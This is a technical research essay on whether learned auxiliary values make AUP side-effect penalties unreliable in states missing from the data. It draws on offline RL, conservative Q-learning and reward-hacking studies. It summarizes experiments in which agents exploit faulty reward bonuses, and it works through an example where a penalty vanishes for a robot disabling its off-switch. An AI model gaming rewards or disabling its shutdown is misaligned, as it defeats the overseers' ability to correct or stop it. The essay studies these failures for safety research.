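The average error in the data bounds the average error under the new policy if there is a limit on how much more often the policy visits any state-action pair than the data do. Angelotti and colleagues give the usual measure, a constant C that caps the ratio of the two visit frequencies for every pair, policy and time step. The policy's average reward error is then at most C times the average error in the data. With C = 100, an average error of 0.01 in the data allows an average error of 1 under the policy. If the policy can reach a pair that the data lack, the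 ratio has zero in the denominator and no finite C exists.

The model-based survey gives a version of the simulation lemma that uses an environment model's average error on its data. This version has an extra term for how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from those of the policy that gathered the data. At γ = 0.97, this term makes the bound uninformative unless the KL divergence between the two policies is below about 0.0001 in every state. Two policies trained for different goals would rarely be that close.

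Statements about average error can therefore go beyond what was proved. Nayebi's abstract describes the parts of the agent's utility as learned to a given mean-squared error, but the multi-step theorem, like the single-round one, assumes that the error is at most ε in every history. This cap enters the failure bound as 4ε/(1 − γ), or about 133ε at γ = 0.97. A mean-squared error of 0.0001 doesn't imply a small cap, since the error could still be 1 in one history out of 10,000.

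Work on reward hacking describes the same gap between accuracy on the data and accuracy under optimization. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a proxy reward correlates with the true reward in the states a reference policy visits, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In AUP, the learned penalized reward corresponds to the proxy, the exact penalized reward to the true reward, and the auxiliary policy to the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the earlier paper's guarantee, which weakens as the optimized policy's visits to states and actions diverge from the reference policy's. The divergence it uses becomes infinite if the optimized policy visits a state-action pair that the reference policy never visits.

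### The step out of the data

In a deterministic environment, if the data consist of whole episodes and the agent starts in a recorded state, it can leave the data only by taking an action in a recorded state that the auxiliary policy never tried there. The state just before the first unrecorded one is in the data. If the auxiliary policy had tried the agent's action in that state, it would have reached the same next state, which would then be in the data too.

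Suppose a robot's auxiliary data cover only the ground floor of a building, because the policy that gathered them never pressed the elevator button. The penalized robot has a delivery upstairs. When it considers pressing the button, the network's value for waiting in the lobby is based on data, but its value for pressing the button isn't. Upstairs, the values for waiting and for acting both lack supporting data, even if the robot only takes ordinary steps, and every state it reaches from then on may be absent from the data.

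A policy can choose the same action as the auxiliary policy in nearly every familiar state and still spend most of its time in unfamiliar ones. This may help explain an experimental result in *Correlated Proxies*. Keeping a policy's state visits close to the reference policy's improved true reward in every environment tested. Constraining its action probabilities instead was hard to tune in some of them, because a constraint strict enough to prevent reward hacking could also prevent useful improvement.

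The argument about untried actions applies to exact states. In a game with billions of states, almost every board differs from all recorded boards in some cell, so a board's similarity to the recorded ones matters instead. An agent can then gradually reach boards unlike those in the data without taking any conspicuously new action. In SafeLife, it might lengthen a row of gray cells one cell at a time. Creating a cell is a familiar action, and each board looks much like the one before, but eventually the current board looks like none of the recorded ones.

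Random transitions can also take the agent outside its training data, even if it avoids untried actions. Suppose a kick has a 1% chance of sending the card down a drain. A dataset with 100 kicks then has a 37% chance of containing no such case, so the robot can repeat a familiar action in a familiar state and reach a state that isn't in the data. Even the no-op can have this result, for instance when a SafeLife spawner creates a yellow cell where none appeared during training.

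### Two reasons to enter a novel state

The task itself often requires the penalized policy to enter states that other policies don't reach. A robot with a delivery upstairs has to go upstairs, and an agent rewarded for removing red cells ends up on a cleared board. Both would probably go there with an exact penalty too. The learned penalty in these states may be too high or too low, depending on the estimator, but the agent didn't go there because of the error.

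The agent sometimes enters a novel state that the best policy under the exact penalty would avoid, because the learned penalty in that state or on the way there is too low. Since the error helps cause the visit, it is more likely to be an underestimate of the penalty than an error in a randomly chosen state would be.

Choosing the route with the lowest estimated cost favors underestimates even if the errors average zero, just as the maximum in Q-learning favors overestimates. Safe reinforcement learning has the same problem with cost critics, which predict future cost or failure. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that zero-mean errors in a cost critic become underestimates when an algorithm minimizes the predicted cost. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that bootstrapping can accumulate these underestimates into a larger bias. In its tests, a standard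 algorithm severely underestimated its costs and did poorly at keeping them within the limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) also identifies underestimated cost as a key cause of constraint violations. A frozen auxiliary network no longer bootstraps, but the penalized agent's own value estimates do, and they can carry a falsely low penalty back to earlier states.

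An underestimated penalty removes a deterrent to entering a state but doesn't reward the agent for going there. Doing nothing always has zero penalty, so the agent still needs some task reward to move toward the state. The exception is when the learned SCALE has become negative, which turns the penalty into a bonus.

Overestimated penalties make the agent avoid a state or stand still in it, but they can also push the agent toward damage. For example, an agent might have two ways to finish a task worth 1. The harmless way has a false penalty of 0.9, and the damaging way has a correct penalty of 0.6. The agent chooses the damaging way because its net reward is 0.4 instead of 0.1. If the harmless way is slightly shorter, an agent with no penalty would have taken it.

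This kind of harm is limited if the learned penalty is never too low. A policy that is optimal for the learned reward then scores at least as well as permanent inaction on the exact AUP reward. Its exact score is at least its learned score, which is at least the score of doing nothing, and doing nothing scores the same under both rewards. The policy can still cause damage, but only where the task reward outweighs the exact penalty. The limit no longer holds if some penalties are too low, and it gives little protection where doing nothing is itself dangerous.

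### Planners and trained policies

A planner can respond to a wrong penalty in a state it has never entered, because it simulates sequences of actions and compares their total penalties. An underestimate several steps ahead can be enough to make it choose that route on the first attempt, and an overestimate can permanently rule the route out. Comparing many sequences also gives the planner more chances to select one with an underestimated penalty. Turner and colleagues' gridworld planners looked nine steps ahead with five actions, which makes almost 2 million possible sequences, although many of them end in the same state.

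During training, the policy gets the penalty only for steps it takes. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues computed the penalty for the chosen action in the current state, so an underestimated penalty on a board had no direct effect on training until the agent reached that board through random exploration or while pursuing the task. PPO would then make the actions that led there more likely if the reward was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. The policy would tend to return to states with underestimated penalties and avoid those with overestimated ones.

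Because λ rose gradually, a penalty error of 6 changed the weighted penalty by only 0.006 at the start, so the agent could learn routes to finished boards with almost no interference. By the end, the same error changed it by 0.6. If the penalty on such a board was too high, the agent would have had to unlearn a route it already used, and if the penalty was too low, nothing discouraged the route as λ rose. Had λ started at its full value, penalties that were too high might have kept the agent from ever finding the board.

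To check a trained policy, one could compare learned and exact penalties in the states it visits. A planner's choices also depend on the states it considered and rejected, so the same check would miss a harmless route that it avoided because of a false penalty.

### How the problem differs from offline learning

In both settings, a Q-function returns values for which it has no data. An offline agent uses the faulty Q-function to choose its own actions, while in AUP the faulty Q-function supplies part of the reward for a different learner, the penalized agent. That agent can predict its future reward perfectly and still behave badly, because the reward includes the wrong penalty. Comparing its value estimates with the rewards it collects would therefore not reveal the problem.

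In AUP, both the states and the actions can be new to the auxiliary network. Offline training evaluates only recorded states, as *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) point out, and *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) observes that most offline methods have no explicit mechanism for unrecorded ones. In AUP, by contrast, a frozen auxiliary network helps set the reward in unrecorded states while the penalized policy is still training.

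Because AUP's auxiliary network is frozen, its errors can't grow through repeated bootstrapping, as they can in offline learning. The penalized agent favors actions whose auxiliary values are close to the no-op's, not actions with high auxiliary values, so an error in either direction can hide a real effect. If the no-op's auxiliary value is 10, a learned value of 10 makes an action look harmless whether its true value is 20 or, like the kick's, 4.

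Because the penalized agent acts in its environment, it gets the correction that Fujimoto and colleagues found missing offline, but only for its estimates of the task reward. If it expects a shortcut to save ten steps and the shortcut saves two, it will learn that. But if the frozen network returns 8 for both kicking the card under the fridge and waiting, the robot will receive no penalty however many times it kicks a card there. Its value estimates will predict that zero penalty more accurately, but no part of its training will compare the 8 with what the robot could still achieve.

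## Have agents been observed moving toward states whose learned values are wrong?

No published study appears to have measured whether agents move toward states whose learned values are wrong when the penalty is built on auxiliary values. Measuring this requires comparing learned and true auxiliary values in the states that the penalized policy visits, which Turner and colleagues did not do in SafeLife. Several related experiments offer indirect evidence, but their results differ on how much of the problem comes from the values.

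### Exact and learned values side by side

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes the experiment closest to AUP. The agent gets a bonus for remaining able to reach possible future goals, so it loses part of the bonus if it breaks something. The researchers tested one version with exact values for the future goals and another with a neural network's estimates. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode at the end of training.

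| World | No bonus | Exact values | Network estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the shortest path | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box that can get stuck in a corner | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes and two coins | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes and three coins | 3 | Ran out of memory | 1.04 |

The researchers had turned off random exploration by then, so the remaining side effects came from the learned policy. The network's estimates prevented most side effects, but the share that remained was larger in more complicated worlds, rising from 12% with the vase to 35% with three boxes.

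Errors in the values may not explain all of this, because the two versions also used different discount factors, 0.99 for the exact values and 0.95 for the network. In the world with two coins, the exact version also trained for ten times as many episodes. The researchers did not measure the network's errors, so the results don't show which states had wrong values. The network learned from the agent's own experience, as did the attainable-utility values in the earlier comparison of penalties by Krakovna and colleagues. Neither experiment tested an agent that relied on a frozen network trained on another policy's data.

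In a fifth world, the sushi restaurant from the earlier example, the agent behaved better with the network's estimates than with exact values. A simpler form of the bonus, which makes no comparison with doing nothing, gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt. The agent did this in every episode with exact values, but only 0.64 times per episode on average with the network, possibly because the estimates weakened this bad incentive.

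### Agents that get worse when they start acting

An agent trained offline often gets worse before it gets better during fine-tuning, when it continues learning while acting. Wang and colleagues think new states are a likely cause, because methods that keep value estimates low do so only for states in the dataset.

In their toy example, an unseen state has an inflated value, and the agent's further visits eventually correct it. The error would remain if the auxiliary network were frozen.

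The measured losses were large. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned nearly optimal policies for simulated robots from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. They tried several methods, including three meant to prevent a drop in performance, but performance fell with every method in at least one of two environments.

They then varied the quality of the offline data and fine-tuned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common online algorithm. On two of three robots, every policy fell to a near-random level before recovering. On the third, the policies that started out better lost more performance. The paper plots these drops without giving their sizes, but elsewhere it calls scores below 0.3 near-random, on a scale where an expert scores about 1.

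Wang and colleagues saved a copy of the offline Q-network and then trained SAC online for 10,000 steps, by which time its performance had generally worsened. On 1,000 states from the expert dataset, they used the saved network to compare the policy's new actions with its original ones. SAC had shifted toward actions with higher values under the saved network. InAC, an offline algorithm that avoids learning from actions missing from the data, generally had not.

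Wang and colleagues conclude that SAC was moving toward unrecorded actions with arbitrarily high values. This is close to the behavior in question, but all the states in the test came from the dataset, so only the actions could be new. SAC also started from the Q-network that assigned those values and is designed to favor actions with high Q-values, so one would expect some shift even if the values were right. The drop in performance suggests that the values were wrong, but the test did not compare them with the actions' actual returns.

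An ensemble is a set of separately initialized Q-networks. Using the lowest of their estimates makes an agent cautious where the networks disagree. According to the paper's main text, ensembles could prevent the drop but often prevented learning as well.

The results in the supplement are less encouraging, and show that ensembles don't reliably prevent the drop in performance. With the lowest of ten estimates, performance on two robots dropped quickly and had not recovered after 700,000 steps. On the third robot, larger ensembles learned faster and their performance dropped less. With the median estimate instead of the lowest, ten networks learned faster than one, but the initial drop was no smaller.

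In the supplement, Wang and colleagues also checked the Q-network's accuracy. They ran the offline policy five times for 1,000 steps, averaged the discounted returns, and compared the average with the Q-network's estimate. Fine-tuning went best when the two were close and worse when the estimate was too high or too low. Here too, they did not separate familiar states from unfamiliar ones.

Their remedy gives some indirect support to the explanation based on new states. The agent follows its offline policy at the start of each episode and hands only the last steps to the policy that is still learning, so a mistake by the learning policy has little time to leave the agent in unfamiliar states. The learning policy gets more steps only when a learned estimate suggests that the combination performs at least as well as the offline policy. Across nine combinations of robot and dataset, this method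 produced about as much final improvement as SAC, with much smaller drops in performance. But it might have worked even if new states weren't the problem, because it limits how much an untested policy can do.

*SMAC* offers a rival explanation, that the good policies found offline and online have quite different network weights, and performance drops as training passes through the bad policies between them. The researchers tested this by blending an agent's weights from before and after fine-tuning. In two tasks where the performance of existing methods dropped during fine-tuning, the blended agents also performed poorly. In a hopping task, three of the four methods improved steadily as the blend shifted toward the fine-tuned weights, and the same three had no drop in training.

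Wang and colleagues similarly found that some 70–30 blends of the old and new weights scored below 0.3, although the starting policies were nearly optimal.

*SMAC* also reports that in two environments, agents trained on datasets large enough to learn an optimal policy from still lost much of their performance when fine-tuning began. This suggests that the drop is not caused simply by too little data. However, all the data came from a policy that succeeded 70% of the time, and even a very large dataset from that policy could lack the states that an exploring agent enters. The two explanations are also compatible, because false values could push an agent toward the bad policies in between.

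Unlike AUP, fine-tuning eventually corrects the wrong values. An inflated task value in fine-tuning also attracts the agent, while an underestimated penalty in AUP normally only removes a deterrent.

### When the values are better than the policy

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* that problems blamed on the value function often come from the policy. They studied methods that learn the values first and derive a policy afterward, so they could vary the two steps separately.

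The method used to derive the policy often mattered more than the method used to learn the values. The main exception was a large maze with rare rewards, where the value-learning method mattered more. In one simulated walking task, agents using the same value-learning method scored 99 when they imitated the better recorded actions and 191 when they adjusted their actions to raise the Q-value while staying near the data. The second approach did at least as well as the first in 15 of 16 settings.

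The researchers also measured an agent's error, meaning how far its actions were from an expert's, in three sets of states: training states, held-out states from the same dataset, and states the agent reached when it acted. They then continued training online in six tasks. In many of these, the error fell in the states the agent reached by acting but stayed flat in both sets from the dataset. The error in the states it reached was the best predictor of its performance.

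This supports part of the concern about AUP, because the agents failed mainly in states that their own behavior led to. But Park and colleagues found that the Q-values in those states were often useful rather than arbitrary. While the agent acted, they adjusted each action slightly to raise the frozen Q-function's output. Both this method and one that kept training the policy against the frozen Q-function improved performance in many of eight tasks, often by a wide margin. Neither would have worked if the Q-values had been noise in the states the agent reached.

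Nudging an action requires only the direction in which the Q-value rises nearby, but the AUP penalty requires the size of the gap between the values of the chosen action and the no-op, which may be very different actions. Suppose kicking the credit card is worth 4 and waiting is worth 10, but the network returns 40 and 100. An agent that wants to keep the card in the open would still correctly wait, because the ranking is right, but the gap is 60 instead of 6, so the penalty is ten times too large. The study also did not sort the states by how much they resembled the data, so the nudges may have helped mostly in fairly familiar states.

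Later papers report less favorable results for the learned values. Examples are the steering experiments in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* and the results on long tasks in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, a paper Park and Frans also worked on.

In the 2024 paper, the researchers also trained two agents to imitate an expert in a maze, giving each a different description of the state that contained exactly the same information. The two agents had nearly identical errors on the training data and on held-out data, yet one performed much better because it made smaller errors in the states it reached by acting. These agents had no value function, but a Q-network could have the same problem. Testing two auxiliary networks on held-out states from the auxiliary policy might therefore not show which one will be reliable for the penalized policy.

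### Learned rewards and faulty rewards

The penalized agent uses the auxiliary network as part of its reward, so studies of imperfect rewards are relevant too. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) shows that a low training error does not guarantee low regret. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes the measure used in that paper, normalized regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible return divided by the difference between the best and worst possible returns. It is 0 for a perfect policy and 1 for the worst policy.

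A learned reward can have a low average error and still lead to the highest possible regret. For example, a robot chooses once whether to work upstairs or in the basement, and stays there. Its true reward is 0.9 per step upstairs and 0 in the basement. Its learned reward is correct upstairs but is 1 per step in the basement. If 1% of the training data come from the basement, the average error is 0.01. But a robot that maximizes the learned reward goes to the basement, so its normalized regret is 1.

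Further training could fix this. Once the average error fell below 0.009, the learned reward in the basement would be below 0.9 and the robot would go upstairs. So a low enough training error protects the robot if the data cover both places, but the rarer the basement is in the data, the lower the error must be. If only 0.1% of the data came from the basement, the average error would have to fall below 0.0009. If none did, as with a frozen auxiliary network in novel states, even a training error of zero would not guarantee that the robot goes upstairs.

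Marklund and colleagues point out that regret, which compares an agent's return with the best possible return, can't be used to tell an agent that does harm from one that merely does less good than it could. They propose comparing instead with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. This matters for AUP because a false penalty on every action could make a robot stand still, which may have high regret but breaks nothing. If a penalty is missing, the robot could break a vase on its way to finishing the task and have much lower regret, as measured by the task reward.

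**Agents that found a faulty reward.** Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, ran controlled experiments in which agents could exploit rewards that were largely absent from their earlier data. They added false bonuses to three simulated robot tasks:

- A robot arm received a one-time reward of 50 if it stayed in a small region for 15 consecutive frames.
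- A four-legged robot received a bonus when it moved forward quickly and hit the ground hard, as if a sensor had failed.
- A running robot received a bonus when it ran fast with its front end low, again as if a sensor had failed.

The agents first trained on data from random behavior, which was unlikely to trigger any of these bonuses, and then learned by acting. Those using the standard algorithm learned to exploit the bonuses at the expense of the intended task. The same thing happened in four grid worlds, where the initial data came from versions without the loophole. In one of them, a switch changed the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10.

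These rewards came from the environment, not from a network's predictions. That difference may matter little for a policy trained as in SafeLife, because its reward also comes from a fixed source.

A more important difference is the size of the incentive. Opryshko and colleagues added bonuses that were worth pursuing for their own sake, whereas a missing penalty is not. The experiments show that standard agents can find large, persistent errors outside their early data, but not how strongly a missing penalty would influence an agent.

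Opryshko and colleagues' method is also evidence that learned values can remain useful beyond their original data. When the agent receives a reward that its learned reward model did not predict, the method trains one copy of the agent with the new experience and one without it. It then scores both copies using the current reward model and Q-function, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower. Agents with this filter performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

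The filter may work partly because both scores come from the same networks, so some of their errors cancel, as they do in the difference between an action's value and the no-op's. But the networks also kept learning from the experience the filter accepted, which a frozen auxiliary network can't do.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as another case of reward hacking when an offline agent chooses an action absent from its dataset because the action's value was badly extrapolated, but it gives no measurements. It also advises developers to log real task performance separately from the training reward. For AUP, this would mean logging the exact penalty as well as the learned one, at least in a sample of states.

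### The missing measurement

A direct test could extend the check suggested earlier for SafeLife, in which the auxiliary policy takes over from states that the penalized policy visits. Researchers would also save the states in the auxiliary network's training data. They would record the penalized policy's states throughout its training, not only at the end, because an early false penalty can teach the policy never to visit a state again.

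Researchers could measure the true gap in a sampled state by restarting the game from it twice, forcing the chosen action the first time and the no-op the second, and letting the auxiliary policy take over after that action each time. That policy might perform poorly in an unfamiliar state, which would make the measured values too low. The researchers should therefore train it further from the recorded states before using it as a reference.

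The number of steps needed depends on how much the returns vary. If they have a standard deviation of 2, averaging 200 runs for each action would estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.2. At 150 steps per run, that is 60,000 steps per state, or 6 million for 100 states, slightly more than the 5 million in a typical SafeLife training run.

The researchers would then group the states by familiarity. In a small grid world, they could count how often each state appears in the auxiliary data. In SafeLife, they could train a classifier to distinguish the penalized policy's states from the auxiliary policy's, much as Kang and colleagues did with images. For each group, they should report how often the penalty is too low, how often it is too high, and by how much, because a single average could hide both kinds of error.

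Large errors in unfamiliar states would show that the penalty is unreliable there, but not that the policy reached those states because of the errors. The task might have led it there anyway. To separate these explanations, researchers could train two auxiliary networks on the same data from different random starting weights, train one penalized policy with each, and then use both networks to compute the penalty in the states that each policy visits.

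Neither network has trained on the unfamiliar states in either set. If each policy tends to visit states where its own network gives a lower penalty than the other network does, the policies are probably responding to errors specific to their networks. If the networks give similar penalties, such errors probably have little influence on where the policies go.

This test would miss errors that both networks share, for instance because the same states are absent from their data. Researchers could detect these errors in a small grid world, where they can compute the exact penalty in every state. They could train another policy with the exact penalty and count how often it enters the states where the learned penalty is too low. If the policy with the learned penalty enters them more often, across enough training runs to rule out chance, the errors have changed where the agent goes.

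## Would conservative value estimates make the penalty safer?

The standard remedy in offline reinforcement learning for value estimates that lack supporting data is to bias them low. An offline agent picks the actions with the highest estimated values, so an underestimate can make it miss a good action, while an overestimate can make it choose a bad one. The AUP penalty, however, is a difference between two estimates, so lowering both can leave it unchanged, increase it or eliminate it.

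### How conservative Q-learning works

The best-known method of this kind is conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It adds a term to the ordinary training loss. In the simplest form, training looks for the Q-function that minimizes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

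Here *D* is the dataset and *y* is the usual target, the reward plus the discounted value estimate for the next state. The rule μ picks actions, and α sets the strength of the new term (earlier, α was the learning rate). The first term pushes down the value of every action that μ might pick, whether or not the data contain it. The second term fits the Q-values to the data.

For Q-values stored in a table, setting the derivative to zero gives the exact effect. Let $\pi_\beta(a|s)$ be the share of recorded visits to state *s* on which the data collector took action *a*. Each update then sets

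$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\,\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}$$

Suppose μ picks an action half the time in some state. The action's value drops by 0.625α if it makes up 80% of the records in that state, and by 2.5α if it makes up 20%. The values of rare actions drop the most because few records pull them back toward their targets.

If α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error, then with high probability every estimate in a recorded state is at or below the true value. The required α shrinks as the data grow. The proof assumes, for simplicity, that the data contain every action at least once in each recorded state.

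This version also lowers values that the data support well. Kumar and colleagues therefore add a term that holds up the recorded actions. The new part of the loss becomes

$$\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\big)$$

and the update becomes

$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}-1\right)$$

An action's value now falls if μ picks it more often than the data collector did, and rises if μ picks it less often. Averaged over the data, the rises and falls cancel. Now let μ be the policy π whose value the Q-function should estimate. Averaged over that policy's choices, each update lowers the values by

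$$\alpha\sum_a\frac{\big(\pi(a|s)-\pi_\beta(a|s)\big)^2}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}$$

which is never negative. The guarantee follows from this. In every recorded state, the policy's expected value under the learned Q-function is at or below its true value, again with high probability and for a large enough α. The guarantee doesn't cover each action separately, and the estimates for common actions can be too high.

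In practice, μ changes during training. Kumar and colleagues let it favor the actions with the highest current Q-values, with a bonus for staying varied, which makes μ proportional to exp(Q). The conservative term then becomes

$$\alpha\Big(\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

The logarithm is a smooth approximation of the maximum, so training lowers the value estimates of the actions that currently look best the most. In offline learning, overestimating the values of those actions would do the most harm.

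### What it did for offline agents

CQL was a large advance in 2020. On D4RL's scale, where an expert scores about 100, it scored 91 with a two-legged robot whose dataset mixed random and expert behavior, while the best alternative scored 3. In medium-sized mazes, a four-legged robot trained with CQL scored 61 and 54 on two datasets, and no earlier offline method in the comparison scored above 8. With 1% of an agent's recorded play on the Atari game Q\*bert, CQL scored 14,012 and the next best method scored 384. CQL's advantage was small on data from a single policy, and with 10% of the Atari data it lost to another method on two of the five games.

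The researchers also checked the guarantee on three datasets for a hopping robot, by comparing the average value each method predicted for its own policy with the return the policy earned. CQL's predictions were too low by 7 to 43. The simpler version, which lacks the term that raises the values of recorded actions, gave predictions that were too low by 23 to 157. Taking the lowest estimate from an ensemble of 2 to 20 networks gave predictions that were too high by at least 2,000 and as much as 26 trillion.

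This is good evidence that CQL prevents runaway overestimates, which could also ruin an auxiliary Q-function. But the evidence concerns the average value of a policy in recorded states. An error of −43 might be serious for an AUP penalty unless it was the same for the no-op and the chosen action, in which case it might be harmless.

Another of their measurements comes closer to measuring a difference between actions. In recorded states, they subtracted the Q-value of the recorded action from the highest Q-value among randomly drawn actions. The result was generally negative with CQL. With BEAR, a method that only keeps the policy near the data, it was generally positive and, on expert data, kept rising during training. So CQL widens the gap in favor of recorded actions, as the theory predicts. The experiment didn't compare the gap with true returns, so it doesn't show whether the gap was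 the right size.

Newer methods have overtaken CQL. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) evaluated ten earlier algorithms with a fixed range of settings and a limited number of trial episodes for choosing among them. The strongest were ReBRAC, which keeps the policy close to the data, and IQL, which never queries the values of unrecorded actions. The paper also combined components of earlier algorithms into a single configurable one, but left out CQL because CQL's "substandard performance does not justify its complexity".

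*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) and *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Park and colleagues, 2026) report the following average scores on D4RL.

| Tasks | CQL, in Kim and Oh | Kim and Oh's method | CQL, in Chae and colleagues | Chae and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots | 67.3 | 83.5 | 77.6 | 88.2 |
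| Mazes | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.6 | 90.5 |
| Robotic hand | 11.7 | 20.8 | 11.7 | 25.9 |

The first row covers different datasets in the two papers. The CQL scores in the other rows are copied from 2020. Jackson and colleagues criticize this habit of copying baseline scores because papers differ in how much tuning they do. Part of the newer methods' lead may therefore come from tuning, though the difference in the mazes is large.

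D4RL is no longer a demanding test. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes the standard D4RL tasks as saturated since 2024 and uses the harder OGBench tasks instead. *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) includes CODAC, a descendant of CQL, in its OGBench comparison. On four tasks where a robot rearranges two cubes, CODAC averaged about 56, compared with about 74 for the paper's own method and 7 for IQL. So the idea of pushing down unsupported values is still useful to offline agents, even if CQL itself is dated.

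### Lower values, same difference

The application to AUP from here on is an inference from the two formulas, not a published result.

In the credit-card example, the exact auxiliary values are 4 for kicking and 10 for waiting. If conservative training lowers both estimates by 3, they become 1 and 7, and the penalty is still 6. If the data cover neither action, both estimates might fall to a floor of 0. Both are then valid lower bounds, but their difference is 0, so the robot can kick the card without penalty.

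Lowering the value estimates for the action and the no-op by the same amount increases the scaled penalty, as long as the no-op's estimate stays above zero. This is because the difference between them is divided by SCALE, which is the no-op's value. For example, if the difference is 6 and the no-op's value is 10, lowering both values by 3 raises the ratio from 6/10 to 6/7.

But CQL rarely lowers two actions by the same amount. Suppose the no-op and the kick are the only two actions, μ picks each half the time, α is 3.2 and the training targets are exact. If the no-op makes up 80% of the records in this state, its value rises by 1.2 to 11.2, and the kick's value falls by 4.8 to −0.8. The penalty for the kick doubles to 12, which errs on the side of caution.

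If the no-op makes up only 20% of the records, its value falls from 10 to 5.2 and the kick's value rises from 4 to 5.2, so the penalty for the kick is now zero. The only change is in how often the auxiliary policy takes each action, since the robot, the card and the conservative term are the same.

CQL's guarantee holds in both cases, because the average of the two estimates is 5.2, below the true average of 7. The simpler version of CQL has a stronger guarantee, since it lower-bounds every action separately, but it doesn't help either. It lowers the estimates for both actions by α, so the difference between them stays the same.

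**Gains in ability.** Conservatism makes a rare action look less valuable, so it exaggerates a loss of ability but hides a gain. Suppose waiting (the no-op) has an auxiliary value of 4, because the operators may soon switch the robot off, and disabling the off-switch has a value of 10. If disabling the switch is rare in the data, its estimated value falls to 5.2, the no-op's rises to 5.2, and the penalty vanishes. This is a problem because AUP should penalize such actions, and they are likely to be rare in the auxiliary data.

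**The practical version.** So far μ has been fixed. When μ is proportional to exp(Q), the conservative term pushes down the higher of two values especially hard. For the kick, that is usually the no-op's value. Solving for the point where the update no longer changes the values gives these penalties, again for α = 3.2 and an exact penalty of 6:

| No-op's share of the records | Kicking the card, fixed μ | Kicking the card, practical version | Disabling the switch, fixed μ | Disabling the switch, practical version |
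|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 6 | 1.7 | 6 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 12 | 3.0 |

The practical version underestimates the penalty in every row. Its conservative term is smallest when the learned values satisfy

$$Q(s,\varnothing)-Q(s,a)=\ln\frac{\pi_\beta(\varnothing|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}$$

so a larger α pulls the difference toward the logarithm of a ratio of frequencies. If the no-op is four times as common as the kick, that is ln 4, or about 1.4. With a very large α, the penalty would depend only on how often the auxiliary policy took each action in that state, and not at all on what happens to the card.

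The units of the auxiliary reward also matter. If the reward for keeping the card in the open were a tenth as large, the exact penalty would be 0.6. With the no-op in 80% of the records, the same term would then pull the penalty up toward 1.4 instead of down. So a common no-op and a rare action raise the penalty for damage when μ is fixed and even, but in the practical version they do so only when the exact difference is smaller than the logarithm.

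These figures assume a tabular Q-function and exact targets. In a neural network, training on one state also changes the values of others, and the targets themselves include conservative estimates. I expect the figures to change a good deal but still depend on the auxiliary policy's behavior.

### Do the newer methods avoid this?

Chae and colleagues object that CQL distorts the values of actions that the data support. Their method first learns how likely the data collector was to take each action. It then penalizes an action's value only if that likelihood is below a threshold, and the penalty grows as the likelihood gets lower. Above the threshold, training is ordinary Q-learning.

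This would improve AUP. If the no-op and the kick are both common, the conservative term doesn't change the difference of 6. But if only the no-op is below the threshold, only its value falls, and the penalty for the kick shrinks again.

Several earlier papers had noted that CQL is sensitive to α. Kim and Oh reduce this sensitivity by keeping the conservative term but training toward targets that follow the recorded behavior for up to five steps. These targets depend less on the learned policy, so a small α is enough, and performance holds up over a wider range of α. A smaller α would also distort the penalty less.

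The change makes an auxiliary Q-function less suitable for AUP, because its values now describe a blend of the data collector's policy and the learned one rather than the best the agent could achieve. Kim and Oh's lower bound, like CQL's, applies only to the expected value of a policy in recorded states.

### The edge of the data

The conservative term averages over states in the dataset, so, as Wang and colleagues noted, it does nothing for a novel state.

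The term can still affect whether the agent leaves the data. In the delivery robot example, the auxiliary policy never pressed the elevator button. The lobby is in the data, so CQL can lower the value of pressing the button there, and the data has no record of that action to counteract this. If the Q-function is stored as a table, that value would fall without limit, so the designer has to set a floor. Kumar and colleagues suggest keeping values between −2/(1 − γ) and 2/(1 − γ), for rewards no larger than 1.

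With γ = 0.97, that floor is about −67. If waiting in the lobby has an auxiliary value of 10, the penalty for pressing the button is 77, or 7.7 after multiplying by a λ of 0.1. If auxiliary rewards are never negative, the floor can be 0 instead, and the weighted penalty is then 1.0. In both cases, the robot is unintentionally penalized for uncertainty, and the penalty is the same whether the button calls an elevator or sets off the sprinklers.

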